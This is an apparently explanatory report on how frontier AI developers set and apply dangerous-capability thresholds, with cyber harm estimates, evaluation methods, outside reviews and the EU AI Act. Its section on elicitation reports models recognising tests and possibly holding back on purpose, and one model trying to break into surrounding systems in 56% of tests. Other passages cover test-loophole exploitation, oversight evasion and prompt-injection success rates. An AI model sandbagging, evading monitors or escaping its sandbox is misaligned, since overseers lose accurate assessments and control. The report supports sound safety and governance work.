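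For phishing, for example, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, with a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues assumed that the model would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion of harm. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm was $67.9 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues present this figure as an illustration. They chose most of the inputs themselves and adjusted the ten baselines to add up to $500 billion. The figure is too high in one respect, because it excludes the help a model gives defenders. It also excludes better results for existing attackers, which would add a further $16 billion if the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts also rose from 10% to 12%. For attacks on large companies, two estimates of the chance of success differed sevenfold.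 Multiplying the chances of success at each step gave 0.084, while Mythos Preview's results in a simulated attack gave 0.60. They used the higher number in the total and did not resolve the difference.

A more serious problem is that the estimate hardly depends on the ability the threshold should detect. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing, fraud and other attacks that take little skill. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm. That is about fifty times the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point, so a threshold based on expected harm alone would fall far below the ability to carry out sophisticated attacks. The comparison is rough, because SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the estimate covers a year.

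Their proposed threshold therefore depends on a test result, and they say it would remain valid even if the dollar figures changed. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the UK's AI Security Institute has used to track the progress of successive models. A model reaches the lowest threshold if it can complete the whole attack within a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The budget has to be fixed because models get further when they can use more tokens. No model had completed the attack before 2026. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

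Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. With the type of interval they chose, however, one success is always enough to meet this condition, so the result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack in each run would trigger the threshold about 40% of the time in ten runs and 92% in fifty.

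Events that spring help make the case for a common threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but the company's policy had no cyber threshold and so required no response. Anthropic could still choose to act, but a common threshold would have triggered duties at both companies.

The expected-harm model is more useful for comparing forms of release. Anterola and colleagues assumed that, compared with an open public service, releasing the weights would double exposure, filters would cut it by roughly half, and restricting access to vetted users would remove nearly all of it. Under these assumptions, the added harm was $135.8 billion with open weights, $39.3 billion with filters and $0.32 billion with vetted users. These multipliers are guesses, but the calculation also gives a target an auditor could check. To bring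 the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under the open public service.

### Why biology has no comparable number

The same method produced no threshold for biological weapons. The number of sophisticated modern attacks is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a whole attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Data on real incidents can eventually correct a wrong estimate about cybercrime, but there are no comparable data for checking an estimate about biological weapons.

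Expert judgment can partly replace the missing data. But in RAND's trial, for example, judges scored each attack plan as a whole rather than step by step. Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise that estimated the chance at every step, covered the whole path, used an explicit baseline and had support across companies. They also found no standard test of the whole path. Current tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, while obtaining materials, preparing a weapon and delivering it depend more on physical work.

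Even good estimates would need regular revision. Anterola and colleagues think that the physical steps still limit how much a model can help an attacker, but that laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening this limit. A low estimate of an attacker's chance of success at one step may therefore be accurate when a developer sets the threshold but too low a year later.

They could only describe what a biological threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each step, giving ranges instead of single figures, and a computer simulation would combine the ranges. A model would meet the threshold if the simulation showed at least a 10% probability that its uplift exceeds a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. The help would also have to be concentrated at the steps that currently stop people.

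### Using risk estimates as a guide

Such difficulties were already the main objection to risk thresholds in 2024. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base release decisions on, but that companies should still use them to help set capability thresholds.

Under one proposal, a company first sets a limit on risk, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. It then models how that damage could happen and looks for capabilities that would push the risk over the limit. Those capabilities become the thresholds, and the company pairs them with safeguards that it estimates would keep the risk within the limit. From then on, it mainly tests for those capabilities.

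Other industries have set explicit limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Most industries compare their risk estimates directly with the limit. American nuclear regulators instead use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate, an approach closer to the one Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

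Setting a limit in advance on how much risk it will accept should make it harder for a company to rationalize the risk of a promising model once the model is ready. A stated limit also lets a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. But a company under pressure can produce a low risk estimate instead of lowering the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improve.

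The cyber estimate supports their position fairly well. It was too uncertain to base a release decision on, but it showed that a threshold for sophisticated attacks could miss most of the expected damage. The benefit is smaller in biology for now, because nobody can say which level of ability corresponds to a given level of risk.

### A rule for AI research based on speed

Because automated AI research has no single path to harm and no precedent, Anterola and colleagues looked for a rule that would fit all three companies' existing thresholds rather than trying to estimate the harm. Under their rule, a model would cross the threshold if it made AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

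The rule comes from comparing OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. OpenAI's refers to progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for "several months", while Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the speed of progress over a year. A company makes two years of progress in a year at double speed, and 15 months of progress in three months at five times the usual speed, so in both cases it ends up 12 months ahead of the trend. Google DeepMind's phrase, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either threshold.

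Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, an increase of about 44 points a year. Their baseline, taken from two earlier Claude models, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore roughly 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, which wasn't enough to cross the threshold.

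The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only over the periods chosen. If progress ran at double speed for five years, a company would be five years ahead of the trend without meeting the rule. The 2.7 for Mythos Preview is already above Anthropic's doubling threshold, though for only a few months, and Anthropic also requires that automation be a plausible cause. The index can't show the cause, since more computing power would also raise the scores. By design, the rule also detects faster progress only after a company has built the improved model. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum that no company could call too strict.

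### Vague wording and changing thresholds

Critics of these policies argue that companies can interpret a vague threshold in their own favor, or rewrite it when a model gets close. In a December 2025 scoring of company frameworks, every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk is tolerable, which Koessler and colleagues recommend doing first. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower biological threshold.

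In their defense, the companies say that precise definitions go out of date. Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance, but the company dropped this approach in October 2024. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. This reason is credible because models reach top scores so quickly. But Anthropic acknowledges that, with this flexibility, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. To address this, it would prefer third parties to decide whether a developer's argument is good enough.

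OpenAI made its largest changes in April 2025, when it reduced its framework's four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to the top two. OpenAI said that these correspond to specific commitments. High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability could create new ones. Removing levels that trigger few duties is a reasonable simplification, but it also removed a public scale that outsiders could use to follow a model's progress before it reaches High. OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance does have a tier below the equivalent of High.

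The same update changed what OpenAI could release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. After the update, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI justified its release of Astra differently, saying that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The Critical threshold therefore requires stronger safeguards but doesn't by itself prevent release.

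Astra is also the best evidence that companies don't always move the threshold. OpenAI had published the definition 16 months earlier, kept the wording when its own model met it, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. The duties attached to the definition were less settled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 update, had criticized the company for not yet working out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still defining new security requirements in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might be at that level.

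Anthropic has revised its policy more often. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it removed cyberattack, a change critics sometimes cite. Anthropic had never set a full threshold for this category. In version 2.2, it listed cyberattack as a possible serious risk but described the threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". Version 3.0 left that question unsettled, and Anthropic continued to test models for cyber capabilities. Anthropic did not explain the removal in the policy's version history. It may have dropped the category because it now reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, which most cyberattacks would not reach.

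The rewording of the upper biological threshold fits the criticism better. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that several models already met the threshold if it was read literally. A month later, in version 3.3, it dropped the phrase "significant help", and version 3.4 kept the change. The new wording is more specific, but it also means that models that had arguably met the threshold in April no longer did.

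A July revision narrowed Anthropic's AI research threshold. The company now says that a model would not cross it by making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, if the overall pace of AI progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic wants to detect progress that leads to still faster progress, and it sees no strong reason to expect such acceleration when the overall pace is constant or slowing. But under the revised threshold, AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the company considered the threshold met, as long as it couldn't replace the whole research staff.

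Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry, arguing that it would be dangerous to stop alone while less careful rivals continue. This separation affects the duties more than the thresholds. The gap is clearest for new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers show their safeguards would hold against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require SL4, a demanding level on RAND's scale of security. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers. For known weapons, it expects to meet the industry-wide standard.

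Other revisions made the policy stricter or broader. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for help to state weapons programs in March 2025. A change deserves more suspicion when it comes just as a model is about to trigger a duty. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Anthropic stopped requiring those safeguards to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's protections, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This may well be right, but the rule would have been more convincing if it could be changed only after outside review.

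Anthropic publishes its revisions, which need approval from its board but not from a regulator. Under SB 53, as Anterola and colleagues read it, a developer faces a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, but not for having a weaker threshold than its competitors. A common minimum would change that only if a public body could audit companies and penalize those that fell short.

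## How a developer shows that a model is below a threshold

A developer that wants to release a model without the heavier safeguards usually argues that the model is safe because it is unable to cause the harm in question (an inability argument). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a nearly pure example. If Google finds that a model has reached none of the capability levels it tracks, the company deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

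Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Causing the harm with the model's help requires the model to have a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would do well on the developer's test.
3. The developer got the model to perform at its best on the test.
4. The model did badly.
5. Nothing has since made the model more capable.

If all five premises are true, the developer doesn't have to worry much about who uses the model or whether its filters hold, because even a clever attacker can't extract an ability the model lacks. But if any premise is false, the argument fails and the developer loses its reason for thinking the model safe, although the model may not be dangerous. A developer that was 95% sure of each premise, with independent chances of error, could be only about 77% sure that all five were true.

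### Whether the harm requires the tested ability

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025 and has since been replaced, the company could keep a model under the lighter ASL-2 standard only if it made a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways of causing each harm, and that no untested way carried substantial risk. The second claim is hard to support because it covers methods that nobody has thought of. For example, a developer that tests only knowledge of virology assumes that attackers need a knowledgeable adviser. A model with mediocre scores on those tests might still help an attacker by writing working instructions for a laboratory robot.

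A developer can make this premise safer by testing for an easier ability that the dangerous one depends on. Anthropic did this for automated AI research, where it would consider its two thresholds ruled out if a model could not complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour programming tasks on its own. This is sensible because a model that can't do a day's programming can hardly replace a researcher. But passing the test doesn't show that a model has the dangerous ability, so the developer then needs a harder test.

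### Saturated tests and the zone of uncertainty

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A high score then says little.

Suppose a developer thinks before testing that a model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold. Every model over the threshold would pass the test, but so would 90% of the models below it. A pass then raises the chance only from 10% to 11%. If the developer used a harder test that every model over the threshold would pass but only 5% of those below it would, a pass would raise the chance to 69%. A developer who has only the easy test still can't tell, after a pass, whether the model has the capability.

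"We found no dangerous ability" is therefore a much weaker claim than "we have ruled it out". To rule out an ability, a developer needs good reason to think that its tests would have found it. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit.

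METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Its results also fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a little further evidence. These are reasonable grounds for that judgement, but METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. In November, METR (2026) was also uncertain about Claude Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

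Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second general risk report, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability are saturated. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, called its lower biology threshold hard to judge. Better tests would reduce the uncertainty, but the most informative ones involve people and take months.

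### Elicitation and models that hold back

Developers train their public models to decline dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure how often it refuses more than what it can do. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find prompts that get around refusals, so it had to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. At a minimum, it had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. It also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as expert prompting, extra software or more fine-tuning.

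OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra's cyberattack tests. The published results come from a version with the wider permissions granted through a program for defenders, rather than from the default product. A developer can go further and fine-tune a model to be as dangerous as possible, which is called worst-case fine-tuning.

Google acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it does in its own assessment, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into that area than it does. For those thresholds, Google may also look at how much its models speed up its own research. This evidence is useful even when models already score near the top of formal tests, but outsiders can't easily see it.

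A model may also do worse than it could because it recognizes a test. Training could have left it more cautious in settings that look like safety tests. A model that expected a high score to bring restrictions would also have a reason to hold back deliberately. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result.

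They also report that models exploit loopholes in tests, which can produce the opposite error, a high score without the ability. OpenAI built a test of this behavior from very hard hacking tasks. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

Developers can look for signs that a model recognizes a test, or train it on similar problems with known answers to see whether its scores jump. Neither method is conclusive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

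### Low scores and comparisons with earlier models

Developers don't run every test on every model. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed the full set only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through it. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in training methods, or six months of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's capabilities. For other models, Anthropic could rely on the earlier assessment.

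Such comparisons remain common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. When Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 5 would act against its developer's intentions, it relied partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low risk of that kind.

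Comparing a new model with an older one takes little work and is often persuasive, but the result can be no more reliable than the assessment of the older model. If Anthropic underestimated Fable 5, it would probably underestimate Opus 5 in the same way. A model that is weaker overall can also be stronger in one area. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, beat Claude Sonnet 4 on a long virology task. A comparison is therefore more convincing when it includes the specific abilities needed to cause the harm.

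### Safety buffers and alert thresholds

An accurate result can also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power before it answers. Better software around a model can raise its scores even if its weights stay the same.

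Developers therefore leave a safety buffer. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a capability threshold. For each of its main thresholds, it also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to signal that a model might reach the main one before the next full assessment. A model that triggers an alert may still be below the main threshold. Google then examines how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response plan, which will usually include safeguards.

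Suppose experts place the real threshold at 60 points on some test. The developer thinks that outsiders might get 6 points more out of the model than its own staff did, that random variation could account for 4, and that new techniques could add 5 before the next assessment. It would then need a 15-point buffer, so it would set the alert at 45. A model that scores 50 is probably below the threshold, but the developer can't safely assume so. If techniques improved twice as fast, they could add 10 points between assessments, and the developer would have to lower the alert to 40 or test twice as often. Google's framework allows for both.

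These allowances are all hard to estimate. Under version 2.2, Anthropic informally forecast how much test results would improve before the next round of testing. The forecasts covered techniques available to a moderately resourced group, and allowed for someone stealing the model or modifying it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service. The company called such effects "very difficult" to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training until the stronger safeguards were ready.

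A wide buffer puts expensive safeguards on more models that are harmless, while a narrow one may give no warning. If a model sets off the alert but Google decides that it is still far from the real threshold, Google may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the first setting was a guess. But the decision depends on the same kind of judgment that the buffer was meant to protect against, so Google should have to publish its reasons for raising the alert threshold.

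### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but also could not rule out the risk.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes biology evaluations ranging from questions about laboratory work to trials with novices and probing by experts. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help with biological weapons. It did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 had this capability. Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

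The uncertainty over the lower biological threshold remained more than a year later, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same biological and chemical protections as Opus 5, again "treating it as having" the lower capability. With such wording, the public never learns whether the model crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, the company also has less reason to pay for a long trial that would settle the question.

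OpenAI made similar decisions about biology in 2025. In June, as its models approached the High threshold, it described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way in August. Bengio and colleagues list among the year's main developments that several companies released models with added safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

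The uncertainty about Astra in 2026 was much shorter, lasting from August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability, to September 1, when it confirmed that Astra met the threshold. During that time, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools. Previously, it had required monitoring only for certain kinds of training and testing.

The precaution proved correct for Astra, and waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. Cyberattack ability is also easier to confirm than biological ability. A working attack on a well-protected browser is direct evidence, and testers can produce one safely on their own machines. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, which is probably why the question about Opus 4 was never settled that way.

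If, as a precaution, a developer treats a model as over one threshold, it has to argue instead that the model is below the next one. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards under its 2025 policy, it also had to confirm that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4 standard. Similarly, it now treats Opus 5 as having the lower biological capability but argues that the model lacks the higher one. The argument about the higher threshold matters more, because the harm would be greater and the company has less experience with the safeguards.

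### When precaution is worth its cost

A calculation shows why a company might apply safeguards to a model that is probably below the threshold. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the model is over the threshold. If the chance that it is over is *p*, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of 100 × *p*, which is greater than their cost whenever *p* is above 1%.

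Only a good test can bring the chance that a model is dangerous below 1%. Suppose again that the chance is 10% before testing, and that the test never flags a safe model but misses some dangerous ones. The table shows the chance that remains after the test finds nothing.

| Dangerous models the test misses | Remaining chance that the model is dangerous | Expected loss without safeguards | Are safeguards worth a cost of 1? |
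|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55% | 0.55 | No |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.1 | Yes, barely |
| 30% | 3.2% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.3 | Yes |

Poor elicitation raises the share of dangerous models that the test misses. A developer whose test misses three in ten of them, instead of one in twenty, would wrongly conclude that it could do without safeguards. For a much weaker model, with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous before any test, the expected loss is 0.1, so the safeguards aren't worth their cost.

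The calculation assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the loss, they are worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 2%. Real safeguards have gaps. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber protections, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers to catch the rest. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

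The loss of 100 is also much harder to estimate than the cost of 1, because a model over the threshold causes harm only if someone tries to misuse it and succeeds. A loss of 100 could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be 10, and the safeguards would be worthwhile only above a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Nobody has the data to choose between these two estimates of the chance of catastrophe for biological weapons.

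Safeguards burden users as well as the developer. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks unrelated to security. If delays to defenders added 3 units of harm, the total burden would be 4 units and the break-even chance 4%. The case for precaution is therefore less clear for cyberattack than for biology, where far fewer people need the blocked information.

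How a model is released can change which precaution to choose. If releasing the model's weights doubled the harm, as Anterola and colleagues assume, the loss would be 200, and the effective precaution would be to keep the weights private. If keeping them private meant losing benefits worth 50, it would be justified only if the chance that the model is dangerous were above 25%.

Finally, the developer pays most of the cost of safeguards, while other people bear most of the loss. If safeguards cost 1 unit and the company would bear only 5 of the 100 units of loss, it would break even at a 20% chance of danger. At a 10% chance, skipping the safeguards would be in the company's interest, even though society's expected loss would be ten times their cost. This is a good reason for rules or outside review, since some companies would make the wrong decision even with an honest estimate of the danger.

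### METR's review of October 2026

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its low estimate of risk. On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The inability argument applies to misalignment too, because a model with bad aims can do little damage if it lacks the skill to carry them out or avoid detection.

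In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that, as a best guess, the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

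The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The criticism is more credible because it went through that process.

If risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. METR's own evidence about capability is also becoming less certain. It failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from automated AI research, again found that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but also that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

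METR had extensive access to private data for the November work, but readers can check little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster. Much of it could be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it.

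## What developers of models below the threshold still owe

A developer that has shown a model to be below every capability threshold still has duties, some from its own policy and others from laws. The legal duties mostly depend on how much computing went into training and how much revenue the developer has, and they often don't match the policy's. A model can be too weak to need special safeguards under its developer's policy and still fall under the strictest part of the EU's AI Act.

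### Google's tracked levels

If a model reaches none of the capability levels in Google's framework, the company can release it without assessing its safeguards under that framework. Google's general safety practices still apply and cover a wider range of harms.

In April 2026 Google narrowed this lightest category. Its framework already had critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google wants to find less extreme risks sooner.

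There are two tracked levels. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of a significant attack. It reaches the other, for stealth and situational awareness, if it can discover and use details of its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, so well that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Cyberattack and harmful manipulation have critical levels but no tracked ones.

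When a model reaches the tracked level for weapons, Google develops safeguards against that use, such as refusal training, monitoring and checks on users. Google then tests these safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. An internal governance body must find that risk acceptable before Google releases the model outside the company. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

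| What Google finds | Before external release | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No level reached | No further steps under the framework | No recommended level |
| Tracked level | Safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and internal approval | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| Critical level | The same steps plus a safety case | RAND's level 2 with additions for misuse, or level 3 or 4 for AI research |

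For the stealth level, Google also periodically assesses high-risk uses inside the company. It can accept the risk without new safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

A tracked level has duties of its own, unlike Google's alert thresholds, which warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes duties that start earlier but criticizes the definitions. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google doesn't explain where one ends and the other begins. It is also unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. These gaps are serious because whether a model needs a safety case depends on how Google interprets the two words.

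Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For models behind the frontier, it may start with a simpler check of the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores to decide whether the full assessment is necessary. Google can also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a dangerous-capability level.

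### What OpenAI and Anthropic still require

OpenAI's policy requires more reporting for models below its thresholds. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers and reports the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. If the scores stay below levels set in advance, the group may recommend no further action. For major releases, even of models below the High threshold, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each danger area and its reasons for releasing the model.

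The policy covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. If OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distills a model that was below High, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the new model's capabilities have increased significantly. (Distilling means training a model on another model's outputs.)

A model below High can still be useful to an attacker. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, the equivalent of High begins at Tier 2, so the lowest tier, Tier 1, gives an idea of what models below High can do. In biology and chemistry, a Tier 1 model may give experts minor help, such as step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. In cybersecurity, it may give material technical help to live attacks that use known methods.

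This is partly because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant for very large harms. It counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles smaller harms through its other safety work.

Basic security measures apply at every tier. For the frontier models that the legal framework covers, OpenAI lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people for access, staff screening and outside security tests. The company must also document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail.

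Anthropic's current policy lists no safeguards for models below its lowest thresholds, but each general risk report must cover every model the company has released to the public, however weak. For each model, the company describes the evidence about its capabilities and behavior, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, although it can discuss similar models together. It must then keep its practices in line with that description or report noteworthy changes. This gives outsiders some ability to hold the company to safeguards that the policy itself doesn't require.

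Anthropic's earlier policy was more specific. Its ASL-2 standard required a usage policy, a published model card, training to refuse harmful requests and security against most opportunistic attackers, even for the company's less dangerous models. Anthropic still uses the ASL labels to describe its present protections, but no longer uses them to define what future models will need, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

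### Claude Haiku 4.5 under lighter safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under ASL-2, a lighter standard than the ASL-3 it had applied to its two most recent larger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. ASL-3 added filters to block dangerous biological requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Haiku 4.5 relied more on the refusals it had learned in training.

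According to Anthropic's *System card*, the model responded harmlessly to 99.38% of prohibited requests, which was not significantly different from the 99.72% for its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5. The lapses that distinguished it from the other models were mostly in scientific areas such as biological and radiological weapons, where it occasionally gave high-level information. Anthropic judged these answers far too general to be used for harm and said it was working on more consistent refusals.

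Anthropic took some care to avoid underestimating the model. It tested several versions, including some trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and reported the version that scored highest on most tests. In the AI research tests, Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% of a set of hard programming problems, below the 50% that would have called for a closer look. It solved 15 of 32 hacking exercises, compared with 22 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was also under ASL-2.

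The decision to use lighter safeguards for Haiku 4.5 was reasonable given the full set of results, but a different selection of tests could have made that decision look much less safe. On one long virology task, Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4, but on another it scored only 0.17 against Sonnet 4's 0.58. Anthropic concluded from the second result that Haiku 4.5 was not reliably good at designing genetic sequences. On part of a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher (0.50 against 0.42) than Sonnet 4.5, which was under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

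A year later, the successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, got the heavier biological safeguards, but Anthropic still tested its biological and chemical abilities only with automated tests, without expert or human trials, because the model was not at the frontier. This matters little for the lower biological threshold, since Anthropic treats the model as having reached it. But the conclusion that Haiku 5.5 is below the upper threshold depends largely on its being weaker than other models that Anthropic had already judged to be below it.

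Weaker models can also need more protection against some threats, such as instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages. On one benchmark of such attacks, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections in its products. Checking a model against a weapons threshold would not reveal this weakness, so a developer needs general safety tests for all its models.

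### The two tiers of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose AI models and another for those with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model above that compute threshold can still fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow task.

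Since August 2025, the provider of any new general-purpose model has owed four things:

- technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, which it must give to regulators on request
- information for companies that build the model into their own products
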